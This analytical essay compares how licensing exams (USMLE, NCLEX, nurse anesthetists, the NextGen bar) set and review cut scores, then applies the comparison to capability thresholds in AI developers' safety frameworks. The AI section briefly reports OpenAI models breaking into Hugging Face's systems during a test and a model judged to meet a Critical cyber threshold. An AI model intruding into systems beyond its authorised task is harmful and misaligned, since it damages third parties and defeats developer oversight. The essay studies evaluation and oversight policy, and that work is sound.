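The panels for Step 2 CK met in March and April 2025, and those for Step 1 in September and October 2024. Because each review used more than one panel within two months, the committee could see how much panels differ when the job has not changed. USMLE did not publish the panels' recommendations or the spread between them, so outsiders can't tell whether the panels recommended 218 or the committee chose it.

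Score precision matters because a small change in the cut greatly changes the chance of passing for candidates near it. Suppose, for illustration, that scores have a standard error of 6 points. A candidate whose true score is 216 would pass 63 percent of the time with the cut at 214 and 37 percent with it at 218.

The 2025 announcement does not estimate how many more people will fail, but a rough calculation is possible. WordDisk gives an average of 246 and a standard deviation of 15 for first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools in 2020–21. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 0.7 percent of the group were below 209, 1.6 percent below 214 and 3.1 percent below 218. The two increases, from 209 to 214 and then to 218, would together have more than quadrupled the failures in this group.

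Graduates of medical schools outside the US and Canada score closer to the cut. In the latest year of Step 2 CK results compiled by Yousmle, a tutoring company, they passed 87 percent of the 16,637 exams they took. Raising the cut from 214 to 218 would increase their failure rate from 13 percent to about 20 percent, or roughly 1,100 more failures a year, if their scores are as spread out as those of US and Canadian candidates and nobody prepares harder in response.

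Candidates may well have prepared harder after the 2022 increase. The fourth year in Yousmle's table has far fewer exams than the years around it, so it was probably the start of the pandemic, which would put the 2022 increase around the start of the seventh year. The overall failure rate was 6.0 percent in the sixth year, 6.5 percent in the seventh and 6.7 percent in the eighth. The largest change came earlier, while the cut was still 209, when the rate fell from 12.2 percent in the first year to 5.3 percent in the fifth.

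### The nurse anesthetists' new standard

NBCRNA kept its 2014 standard at two successive reviews. After the 2017 study, it did another practice analysis in 2022 and convened another panel. In 2023 it accepted the panel's recommendation to reaffirm the standard, effective January 2024.

NBCRNA changed the passing standard for its National Certification Examination on July 1, 2026. Its *NCE Passing Standard Update* describes the change as part of a routine review cycle and as an adjustment that better reflects "current professional knowledge and competencies," but doesn't give the size or direction of the change. The exam's content and format stayed the same.

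Apex Anesthesia, which sells preparation courses, was more specific. In *The NCE Passing Standard Is Changing*, it calls the change an increase and connects it to pass rates. According to the company, the board has aimed for a first-time pass rate in the low to mid 80s, and the rate had recently climbed to about 90 percent.

The pass rates fit this account. *DNAP Program Statistics*, from TCU, a university that trains nurse anesthetists, lists national first-time rates between 83.4 and 85.2 percent from 2018 to 2023, then 89 percent in 2024 and 89.3 percent in 2025. NBCRNA's *Annual NCE and SEE Report* (2023) confirms the figures for 2021 and 2022 and counts 2,794 first-time candidates in 2022. With that many candidates, chance would typically move the rate by about one point between years, so it can't explain a jump of five.

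The timing also raises the question of whether the pass rate prompted the review. NBCRNA cites a recommended interval of four to five years between standard-setting studies, but the new standard took effect only two and a half years after the reaffirmed one. The short gap doesn't prove that it did, since the board had also gone back to a panel after three years in 2017. Steady pass rates in the mid-80 percent range don't show that the board had a target either, because a fixed cut and a stable group of candidates would also produce them.

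To bring the first-time pass rate back from 89.3 to 84 percent, the board would have to raise the cut by about a quarter of a standard deviation of candidates' ability. With the number of candidates in 2022, about 150 more people a year would fail their first attempt.

### Whether cuts only go up

Boards call their standards absolute, meaning that a candidate passes by being good enough for the job, however well everyone else does. Critics could object that if a board raises its cut whenever candidates improve, the standard is really relative to the group. They could point to the nursing exam, whose cut has risen 13 times and never fallen, and to Step 2 CK, where failures fell by more than half under the old cut before the committee raised it twice.

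Standard-setting methods can produce this result even when nobody intends it. In the Hofstee method, which NBCRNA uses alongside Angoff, panelists state acceptable failure rates as well as acceptable cuts. In the earlier example, the line between the panelists' limits crossed the curve of actual failures at a cut of about 67. If every candidate improved by 3 points and the panelists gave the same answers, the crossing would move to about 69, so the cut would rise by more than half of the improvement. The failure rate would fall from about 15 percent to 13 percent, whereas it would fall to 11 percent if the cut stayed the same.

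Angoff panels can be influenced in the same way if they see real candidates' results. The committee that oversees the USMLE also sees performance trends, though trends are useful for planning and for spotting errors in the scale.

Chance can also drive a cut upward if a board finds increases easier to adopt than decreases. Suppose the job and the candidates stay the same, and panels' recommendations vary around a constant average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the board adopts any recommendation above the current cut and ignores any below it, the cut is always the highest recommendation so far. On average, it would be 1.1 points above the panels' average after one review and 2.3 points above after four.

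Boards sometimes decline to raise a cut. The USMLE committee left the Step 1 cut unchanged in 2024, and NCSBN upheld the registered-nurse standard at its latest review even though more candidates were passing than in 2022. The Step 1 decision is weaker evidence against the objection if Step 1 candidates had not been improving, because a committee that followed the pass rate would then also have left the cut unchanged.

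NBCRNA's 2017 decision is similarly ambiguous. NBCRNA's *Summary of NCE and SEE Performance and Clinical Experience* gives a first-time pass rate of 82.6 percent for the year to August 2017, against a five-year average of 85.6 percent. A board trying to keep the pass rate near the average would have had some reason to lower the standard, and NBCRNA did not. But keeping a standard when results are poor and changing it when they are good is also consistent with a ratchet, in which the standard only rises.

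A board can have good reasons to raise its standard after candidates improve. Better training may show that safer practice is achievable, and patients benefit if it becomes the minimum. NCSBN argued that new nurses were caring for sicker patients, a reason based on the job itself that would hold whatever the pass rate. A board that raises its standard because too many people are passing should say so and accept that the standard is partly relative to the group taking the exam.

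A rising pass rate may also come from drift in the scale, in which case raising the cut only restores the old standard. NBCRNA's five-point jump in one year could have come from better preparation, a leak or some other change in 2024. A board should check its scale for drift before it asks a panel what the standard should be. Otherwise it may correct the same error twice, once by repairing the scale and once by raising the cut.

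### Safeguards for changing a cut

The first protection is to have one group recommend the cut and another decide it. The USMLE's panelists have no affiliation with the program, and at NBCRNA the governing body reviews the panel's recommendation and can adjust it before ratifying it. This makes it harder for a board to choose a convenient number and call it expert judgment. The protection is weaker if the board keeps the recommendation private, because outsiders can't see when the board has departed from it. Publishing the panel's number, its standard error and the board's reason for any difference would take little work.

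A board can guard against the cut moving in only one direction by fixing its decision rule before the panel meets. For instance, it could commit to treating a recommendation 4 points below the current cut the same way as one 4 points above. It could also record the panel's ratings before and after the judges see results from real candidates, and publish both sets. If the cut rises only after the judges see the results, the candidates' performance has influenced the standard.

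A program should also set the effective date before its committee meets. On May 7, 2025, before the committee met, USMLE (2025) announced that any change to Step 2 CK would apply from July 1, so the committee could not pick a date after seeing who would be affected. Candidates had 55 days' warning that the cut might change, but only 15 days' notice of the new number. In 2022 they had 81 days. A longer notice period gives people more time to prepare, but it also encourages those worried about the new cut to take the exam early. Pass rates just before and after the change then describe different groups of candidates.

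Neither program applied its new standard to people who had already taken the exam. A score of 215 on Step 2 CK passed on June 30, 2025, and failed on July 1. Applying the new cut to earlier results would be worse than this seemingly arbitrary difference, because doctors already in training would lose a pass they had earned under the published rule, and every past decision would stay open to revision. Earlier results should also stand when a cut falls, since people who failed under the old standard can retake the exam under the new one.

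It also helps to change one thing at a time. NBCRNA kept the same exam content and format when it changed the cut in July 2026, so if the pass rate falls sharply in the second half of the year, the new cut is the obvious explanation. NCSBN changed the test plan and the cut together in April 2013, and nobody could be sure how much each change contributed to the fall in the pass rate.

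## Can the old cut survive a redesign of the exam?

A board that changes only its cut score can see afterward what the change did. A redesign replaces the questions, the skills they require and often the scoring, all at once, yet the board must still tell the first candidates what score will pass.

### Why equating stops working

Equating corrects for differences in difficulty but assumes that both forms measure the same thing. Suppose an old law exam gives 80 percent of its marks for knowing rules and 20 percent for drafting documents, and its replacement splits the marks evenly. One candidate earns 80 percent of the marks for rules and 60 percent of those for drafting, so she scores 76 on the old exam and 70 on the new one. Another earns 76 percent on both skills and scores 76 on both exams. A conversion table gives only one new score for each old score, so it cannot be right for both candidates.

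A table could still be right on average for one group of candidates, but the average depends on the group's mix of skills, which a new exam tends to change. If law schools respond by teaching more drafting, the table will be wrong for the next class.

New question types can cause the same trouble even when the exam covers the same subjects. Choosing an answer from four options takes somewhat different abilities from writing one out, and written answers need graders, who make errors of their own.

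### What each kind of link lets a board claim

In a 2006 handbook chapter, Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, who devised the measure of group differences described earlier, sorted the links between tests into three kinds. Equating is the strictest, prediction is the loosest, and scale aligning falls between them. Scale aligning includes concordance, which is usually used for tests that measure similar but not identical things.

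| Link | What it requires | What a board may say about its old cut |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same content and reliability, and the same conversion for every group | Anyone who reaches the matching score has met the old standard |
| Concordance | Similar content, and usually one group that took both tests | In this group, the same share of people reached the matching score as reached the old cut |
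| Prediction | Scores that correlate | People who scored exactly at the old cut average this much on the new test |

An invented example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose the same people take an old and a new exam, scores on both average 72 with a standard deviation of 10, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. The old cut is 68, which about 66 percent of them reach. A concordance also puts the new cut at 68, so the same share pass. Predicting new scores from old ones gives a cut of 68.8, because predicted scores fall closer to the average, and a board that adopted it would pass only 63 percent.

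The concordance keeps the pass rate steady, but different people pass. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 19 percent of the group would pass one exam and fail the other. Ordinary measurement error accounts for some of that, since about 13 percent of the same group would pass one and fail the other even with two properly equated forms with a reliability of 0.9. The remaining 6 percentage points arise because the two exams are less closely related than equated forms are, and no choice of cut can remove them.

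### The NextGen bar exam

Most American states license lawyers with an exam written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), and each state or territory sets its own cut. On the Uniform Bar Examination, which most of them use, cuts are usually between 260 and 270 on a 400-point scale. In July 2026, ten jurisdictions switched to its replacement, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination.

The new exam tests eight areas of law together with practical skills such as legal research and advising clients. According to NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), separate multiple-choice questions carry 49 percent of the score, sets of questions about a single client's situation carry 21 percent, and longer tasks such as drafting a memo from a file of documents carry 30 percent. Graders now mark written answers against a fixed list of criteria instead of relative to one another. These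 changes made it impossible to equate the new exam to the old one.

NCBE gave the new exam its own scale, from 500 to 750. Chen, Wang and Kane (2025) explain that the scale had to look different from those of the old bar exam and other well-known tests, and that its scores should not be mistakable for percentages. NCBE based the scale on a full-length prototype that more than 2,000 people took in October 2024, about three months after sitting the bar exam. It set their average score at 625 and the standard deviation at 35.

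In May 2025, NCBE convened a standard-setting panel of 84 people from 40 jurisdictions (Schwartz, 2025). They first had to agree on a performance standard. NCBE's Kara Smith (2025) reports that people tend to begin by picturing an ideal lawyer, so the facilitators kept bringing them back to what protecting the public requires. The panel settled on a candidate who can handle routine, uncontested matters with minimal supervision but needs help with complex writing and with judging how strong a case is.

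The panel used the Angoff method for multiple-choice questions. For written answers it used paper selection, in which each panelist reads real responses and picks two that only just deserve to pass, without seeing the graders' marks. If the two had earned a 3 and a 4, the threshold lies between those marks. The panel then did a Hofstee exercise as a check. Schwartz reports that the three methods' results "converged closely" but does not give the figures.

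Separately, NCBE used equipercentile linking to build a concordance between people's scores on the prototype and their scores on the July 2024 exam. It then combined the concordance with the panel's results and estimates of how many people would pass at each cut. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a cut between 610 and 620 and matches the old cuts to that range point for point, from 260 at 610 to 270 at 620.

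NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) states that that table is not a concordance, though it resembles one. NCBE explains that a concordance gives only one view of how two exams relate, and that the question types on these two differ materially. So the table is partly a policy decision. Its regularity is convenient for states, but statistical links are seldom so regular. When NCBE ran a second concordance in January 2026, some new scores matched no old score and others matched several.

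### Volunteers and real candidates

The second concordance came from the beta test, a full rehearsal that 1,500 people completed about six months after taking the July 2025 bar exam. They averaged 617.5, 7.5 points below the prototype group, and fewer of them reached each possible cut.

| Old cut | Recommended new cut | Prototype group passing | Beta group passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 610 | 65.5% | 61.0% |
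| 265 | 615 | 58.2% | 54.0% |
| 270 | 620 | 52.9% | 47.5% |

The beta group would have needed cuts three or four points lower to pass at the same rates as the prototype group. NCBE acknowledges "a systematic downward shift" in the new scores that match each old cut. It attributes the shift to differences in preparation and effort and did not change its recommendation.

I think that was the right call, 

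because the shift went in the direction that weaker preparation would push it. The old scores came from people who had studied for months with a license at stake, while the new ones came from volunteers with nothing at stake and months to forget what they had learned. Volunteers' new scores therefore understate what they could do, and a concordance built on them matches each old cut to a new score that is too low. Lowering the cut to fit the beta results would have made this error worse.

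The same reasoning casts some doubt on the original recommendation, because the prototype group were volunteers too. In an earlier NCBE trial, in January 2024, volunteers answered fewer of the questions reused from the old bar exam correctly than real candidates had. They did not seem to rush or skip questions, so NCBE attributed the difference to preparation. If the prototype group were similarly underprepared, real candidates will find a cut of 616 easier to reach than the old 266. The panel's Angoff ratings offer some protection, since they don't depend on how hard volunteers tried. The Hofstee check offers less if it used the prototype group's failure rates, because high failure rates lower a Hofstee cut.

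### What the states decided and the first results

States can pick any cut, even one outside the recommended range, and small differences change who passes. In the prototype group, 12.6 percent of people would have passed with a cut of 610 but not 620. The standard error of measurement is about 11.5 points, more than the width of the recommended range. A candidate whose true score is 615 would pass about 67 percent of the time with a cut of 610 and 33 percent of the time with a cut of 620.

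Washington's supreme court lowered the passing score on the old exam by six points to fit the new one. FindLaw, a legal information site, describes the change as a way to create "parity" with the new scoring. The court also let people who had taken the exam since 2020 reapply if their scores now qualified. Otherwise, a person who had failed the old exam could have been kept out of the profession while others entered with an equivalent score on the new one. In the prototype group, a six-point drop within the recommended range raises the pass rate by about seven or eight percentage points.

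The link also affects lawyers who move, because states can accept scores earned elsewhere. Scheer (2026), in *The Promise of Portability*, explains that NCBE will equate scores within the new exam and use concordance to connect old scores to new ones. A state that accepts both will treat a 266 on the old exam and a 616 on the new one as the same qualification. NCBE cautions that a concordance is not meant to predict exactly how an individual would do on the other exam.

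Few results are available so far. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the exam in July. Another 647, a fifth of those registered, could not take it because of a technical failure at a site in Washington. NCBE offered a September sitting on the same scale and planned to report the first average, combining both sittings, in October.

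That average will be weak evidence of whether the cut moved. The ten jurisdictions, which include Guam, Palau and the US Virgin Islands, are hardly representative of the country. Pass rates also change a lot without a redesign. In Georgia, which was not among the ten, the July pass rate fell from 73.3 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in 2026, according to Law360's *Georgia's July Bar Exam Pass Rate Drops to 64%*.

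### The redesigned nursing exam

By contrast, NCSBN kept the logit scale and the cut of 0.00 for registered nurses when it redesigned the NCLEX in April 2023. The redesign added case studies that test clinical judgment, meaning how a nurse notices a problem, works out what is wrong and decides what to do.

To do this, NCSBN had to find out how hard the new questions were on the old scale. From 2017 it gave some candidates an unscored research section of new question types. The ordinary questions had already placed each candidate on the logit scale, so analysts could use the same candidates' answers to the new questions to place those questions on it too.

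Many of the new questions also give partial credit, which the basic Rasch model can't handle. The usual extension, the partial credit model, gives each additional point its own difficulty. Take a two-point question whose first point has a difficulty of -0.5 and whose second has a difficulty of 0.5. A candidate with an ability of 0.00 has a 27 percent chance of no points, a 45 percent chance of one and a 27 percent chance of two. On average this candidate earns one point, compared with about half a point if only a perfect answer counted. The model accounts for this difference, so the extra points from partial credit don't by themselves raise the candidate's estimated ability.

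The pass rate for first-time candidates educated in the United States then rose from 79.9 percent in 2022 to 88.6 percent in 2023. Since these figures cover a single group, a change in the mix of candidates can't explain the rise. The 2023 figure also includes people who took the old exam from January to March. If they were a quarter of the year's candidates and passed at the 2022 rate, about 91.5 percent of those who took the new exam passed.

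One explanation is that 2022 was the unusual year and that candidates in 2023 were back to normal. The same group's pass rate was about 88 percent in 2018, under the same cut, and the classes that graduated in 2022 had trained during the pandemic. Another is that candidates' ability really improved, because nursing schools had years of notice of the redesign and taught clinical judgment more deliberately.

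The third explanation is that the redesign made the exam easier to pass. Candidates in the research section had little practice with the new formats and no reason to try hard, so the new questions may have looked harder than they were. Once schools taught the formats and the questions counted toward the score, candidates would get more credit than they deserved. The volunteers may have introduced the same bias into the bar exam's concordance.

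A rough calculation shows how large the error would have to be to explain the whole rise in 2023. If the 2013 increase of 0.16 logits caused all of the seven-point fall that came with it, the 2023 rise is worth about 0.18 logits. In the shortest version of the new exam, 18 of the 70 scored questions belong to case studies. If every question counted equally, those 18 would have to be about 0.7 logits easier than NCSBN had estimated, or less if questions worth several points count for more. An error that large should have shown up in routine checks of question difficulty, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though a smaller error could explain part of it.

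NCSBN could test this with answers it already has. Most questions on the new exam are of the older types. If candidates improved on those as much as the pass rate suggests, they were better prepared, unless the older questions had leaked. If they improved only on the case studies, the link is suspect. Results for candidates educated abroad would also help, since recovery in American nursing schools would not have raised their scores.

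### Who bears the error

A program that redesigns its exam can keep the pass rate steady, keep the standard steady or set a new standard. Each choice can go wrong, and each harms different people when it does.

| Choice | What the program relies on | Who pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pass rate | The new candidates being as able as the old ones | Competent candidates in a strong year, the public in a weak one |
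| Keep the standard | A sound link between the two exams | The public if the link is lenient, candidates if it is strict |
| Set a new standard | A panel's judgment of an exam nobody has yet taken for real | The first candidates, and anyone compared with holders of the old credential |

Keeping the pass rate steady is the easiest option to defend in the first year, because nobody's chances appear to change. If NCSBN had held the rate at its 2022 level of 79.9 percent in 2023, nearly 17,000 more first-time, US-educated candidates a year would have failed, based on the number of candidates in 2025. The pass rate alone can't show whether candidates were better prepared or the exam had become easier. If they were better prepared, holding the rate would have failed some of them only because 2022 was a bad year. If the exam had become easier, the decision to leave the cut alone is now putting patients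 at risk.

NCBE used all three approaches. It had a panel set a new standard, used a concordance to try to preserve the old one, and estimated pass rates to show the consequences. Combining them protects a board against a large mistake in any one, but makes the final cut score hard to interpret. If real candidates pass at a much higher rate than they did on the old exam, a state won't be able to tell whether the cut is too low or the new exam measures something the old one missed.

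The first live sittings will give better evidence, since candidates will have prepared and be trying to pass. NCBE plans to compare scores, agreement between graders and question statistics with benchmarks from the prototype and the beta test. Those benchmarks came from volunteers, so better-prepared candidates should beat them even if nothing is wrong. A firmer test would be to have a new panel rate live questions and answers, and to set the panel's date before the results are known.

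## What do AI safety frameworks use as a cut score, and when must they review it?

AI developers often replace their evaluations within months, while the bar examiners had years to plan their redesign. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the 12 contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

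### A threshold in words

A capability threshold is the counterpart of a performance standard. One of the four in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Like the description of the minimally competent candidate, this threshold states an ability in words, and somebody has to choose the evaluation cut, which is the test result that would show that a model has that ability.

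Licensing boards publish both a description of the standard and the cut score, or at least tell candidates what score will pass. Most AI developers publish only the description. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and because fixed tests might miss new risks or lead to warnings too early. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no fixed set of evaluations either. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign each model a risk level after seeing the results of tests the company considered relevant.

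OpenAI comes closest to having a cut score in the ordinary sense. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes running automated evaluations before release and comparing the results with performance levels it chose in advance. OpenAI treats the evaluations as proxies, and some of them can show only that a model has not reached a threshold. Suppose a developer has 40 hacking tasks and decides that a model solving fewer than 10 cannot have reached the threshold. A model that solves 5 needs no further testing, but one that solves 15 goes on to expert testers and outside evaluators, who might still conclude that it falls short. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

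A low score is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. License candidates want to pass and try their best, whereas a model may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers, unlike candidates, can also benefit from a low score, because it spares them from having to add stronger safeguards.

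### How the rule for doubtful cases moves the cut

When test results are uncertain, the same threshold can lead to very different evaluation cuts. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model has. Suppose a threshold corresponds to 50 on some scale and the standard error of a model's score is 4 points. A developer that acts unless it is 95 percent confident that the model is below 50 will act at any score above about 43.4. A developer that acts only when it is 95 percent confident that the model is above 50 will wait for a score of about 56.6.

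The cuts under those two rules are 13 points apart, though the wording of the threshold is the same. With a standard error of 3 instead of 4, the first cut rises to 45.1 and the second falls to 54.9. A developer that follows the cautious rule can therefore let a more capable model through without extra safeguards by making its test more precise. That is fine if the test really is more precise, but outsiders can't check this unless they know the rule and the test's precision.

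OpenAI applied the cautious rule to Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. The threshold was Critical, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In cybersecurity, this level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out sophisticated attacks on such targets with little guidance. In August, OpenAI said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule this level out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after further evidence and evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

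Some outsiders thought a different OpenAI model had already met the Critical criteria. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought the model looked "awfully" like one that met the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also thought it met them on a plain reading.

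OpenAI could reasonably disagree, because one successful intrusion doesn't show that a model could break into "many" well-protected systems, and the critics were not working from OpenAI's test results. But the second half of the definition covers a model that plans and carries out an attack by itself, and a single case might be enough to meet it. The dispute is over what counts as a well-protected target and how much help is "little." Kane's warning about vague performance standards applies here, since people cannot agree on whether even a known event meets the definition.

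Developers who prefer judgment to a published number still have a good argument. A score that shows a dangerous ability on one test means nothing on the test that replaces it, and a company that commits to a number may end up following it after it has stopped making sense. Anthropic accepts that its flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

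### Frameworks with numbers

METR names Magic and xAI as companies whose policies, unlike most, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Their experience shows that problems can arise with a published number.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its trigger at 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Reaching that score obliged the company to have proper evaluations for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, before developing its models much further. Magic used coding skill as a stand-in for general capability, so the cut did not correspond to any of the dangers in its policy.

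Other companies' models soon passed Magic's 50 percent trigger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 65.9 percent for its R1 model in January 2025 and released the model for anyone to download. A model that scored 50 percent today would be well behind the leading ones. The figure is also hard to interpret over time, because LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that models cannot have seen them in training, and Magic's trigger included no equating to correct for changes in difficulty.

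Magic's policy allows the company to raise the threshold, reasoning that evidence may show stronger models to be safe. Unlike a higher cut score on a licensing exam, a higher capability trigger loosens the standard, because more capable models can then go ahead without the extra precautions. If the benchmark has become easier, though, a higher trigger may only restore the original standard. A reader who sees the figure go from 50 to 70 cannot tell whether the standard was loosened or restored without some link between the old and new problems.

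The numbers in xAI's framework of August 2025 are limits on how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, and they hardly depend on how capable it is. The company committed to deploying a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A weak model and a strong one could both answer 4 percent of forbidden requests, but the strong one's answers would be far more dangerous.

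Even as a measure of safeguards, 1 in 20 is not very informative by itself. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tried 50 times would have a 92 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a model might refuse some requests every time, but the cut still depends on how persistent an attacker the developer has in mind, and the figure does not include that. A benchmark like this does not become saturated as a coding benchmark does, but a developer can train its models to pass it, much as schools teach to a test.

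Numbers can also appear in the description itself. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

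This threshold depends on an estimate of the normal pace, which nobody can observe directly once AI is doing much of the work. If the normal pace were a sixfold improvement a year, a 36-fold improvement in one year would cross the threshold. If it were twelvefold, crossing would take a 144-fold improvement. An 81-fold improvement would therefore count as a doubling of the pace under the lower baseline but not under the higher one.

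The latest proposal for a number came on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI suggested that developers agree on shared capability thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposed basing them on perplexity alongside other evaluations. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, usually called a token:

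perplexity = e^-(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Unlike a test with a maximum score, perplexity can keep distinguishing models as they improve, though it can never fall below 1. But the result depends on which text the developer uses and how its software divides the text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. They would also need to keep the text out of the training data, just as exam boards need to keep anchor questions from leaking. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it might indicate when developers should look harder for dangerous skills, as Magic's trigger was supposed to, but it wouldn't show that a model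 has any of them. OpenAI gave no figure for the first threshold, but said that developers should be able to monitor what the model is doing before going beyond it.

### What the review clauses require

All 12 policies in METR's December 2025 comparison include some provision for updates, and several have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and was on version 3.4 by July. Meta reissued its framework under a new name. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets its legal duties, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as "the foundation" of its own approach.

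Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI still used the old threshold for its decision on Astra two weeks later. At the end of September, it published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for the evidence it wants before continuing a training run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

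The table lists the reviews that developers have promised. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, are based on the framework versions in force in December 2025.

| Developer | Scheduled review | What the review is about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months; outside review about once a year | The risks of its models and whether they have crossed a threshold; the outside review covers procedure |
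| OpenAI | At least every 12 months | Whether the *Frontier Governance Framework* is adequate and needs updating |
| Google DeepMind | Yearly, or sooner if needed | The framework |
| Microsoft | Every six months | How the framework might need to improve |
| Meta | At least yearly | The framework, with updates "as appropriate" |
| Amazon | At least yearly | The framework |
| G42 | External review | The framework |

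Governments have begun to add requirements. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Law or code | Duty |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something has undermined it; update the model report every six months for the most capable models |
| California, SB 53 | Review the framework yearly; publish a justification within 30 days of a material change |
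| New York, RAISE Act | Review the framework yearly, once the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 |

The six-month rule for model reports does not always require an update. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update a report, and that no update is needed if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

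### Does anyone have to defend an unchanged threshold?

When NCSBN reviews the nursing exam, its board must vote even if it keeps the standard, and it votes after hearing from a panel that was free to recommend a different one. None of the AI clauses clearly requires an equivalent process, though some come closer than others.

Anthropic reports most often, and each of its Risk Reports must discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. This does not show whether the thresholds are in the right place, just as the number of candidates who passed an exam does not show whether its cut score is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers two rewritten thresholds in a section on policy changes. The policy does not require the company to explain why other thresholds stayed the same.

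Anthropic once had a commitment much closer to a standard-setting review. In March 2025, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. This would have been an event trigger, and it would have covered thresholds nobody had complained about. The commitment appears in the changelog of the current policy but not in its main text.

Outside reviews don't routinely check Anthropic's thresholds. The yearly third-party review assesses whether the company followed its own procedures and explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes." A fuller external review would examine the company's reasoning and could well cover the thresholds. It is required only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to have crossed the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees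 the company, asks for one. If that threshold were badly set, Anthropic might never make the judgment that triggers the review.

OpenAI must assess each year whether its framework is adequate, which is the right question, and it considers changes in what models can do, among other factors. Somebody at the company must therefore conclude, at least implicitly, that the thresholds it keeps are still good enough. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasons only for material updates, so an assessment that ends in no change may leave nothing for outsiders to read. The company's legal department also oversees the updates, and its main concern will naturally be whether the framework satisfies the law.

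OpenAI uses a better rule for individual models. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. A licensing board could do the same for its cut score, and OpenAI could do it for its thresholds.

Meta's regular exercises with outside experts resemble a practice analysis. The experts look for new ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta designs new tests if they find any. The exercises have no step where the experts check whether existing thresholds are still in the right place, so that would have to happen in the yearly review. The other developers' yearly or half-yearly reviews cover thresholds along with everything else in the document, and a reviewer could complete one by deciding that nothing needs to change. G42's external review is independent, which matters more if the reviewers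 choose what to examine.

California's law gives developers a reason to leave thresholds alone. A company that makes a material change, in either direction, has to publish a justification within 30 days. If it keeps the old wording while its tests become useless, it still has to carry out the yearly review but doesn't have to explain anything to the public. Lawmakers presumably wanted to stop companies from quietly weakening their promises, and the rule makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't address standards that weaken because nobody updates them.

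The Illinois audits could help if auditors are allowed to question the thresholds themselves. If auditors only check whether a company followed its framework, the audits will have the same limits as Anthropic's procedural review.

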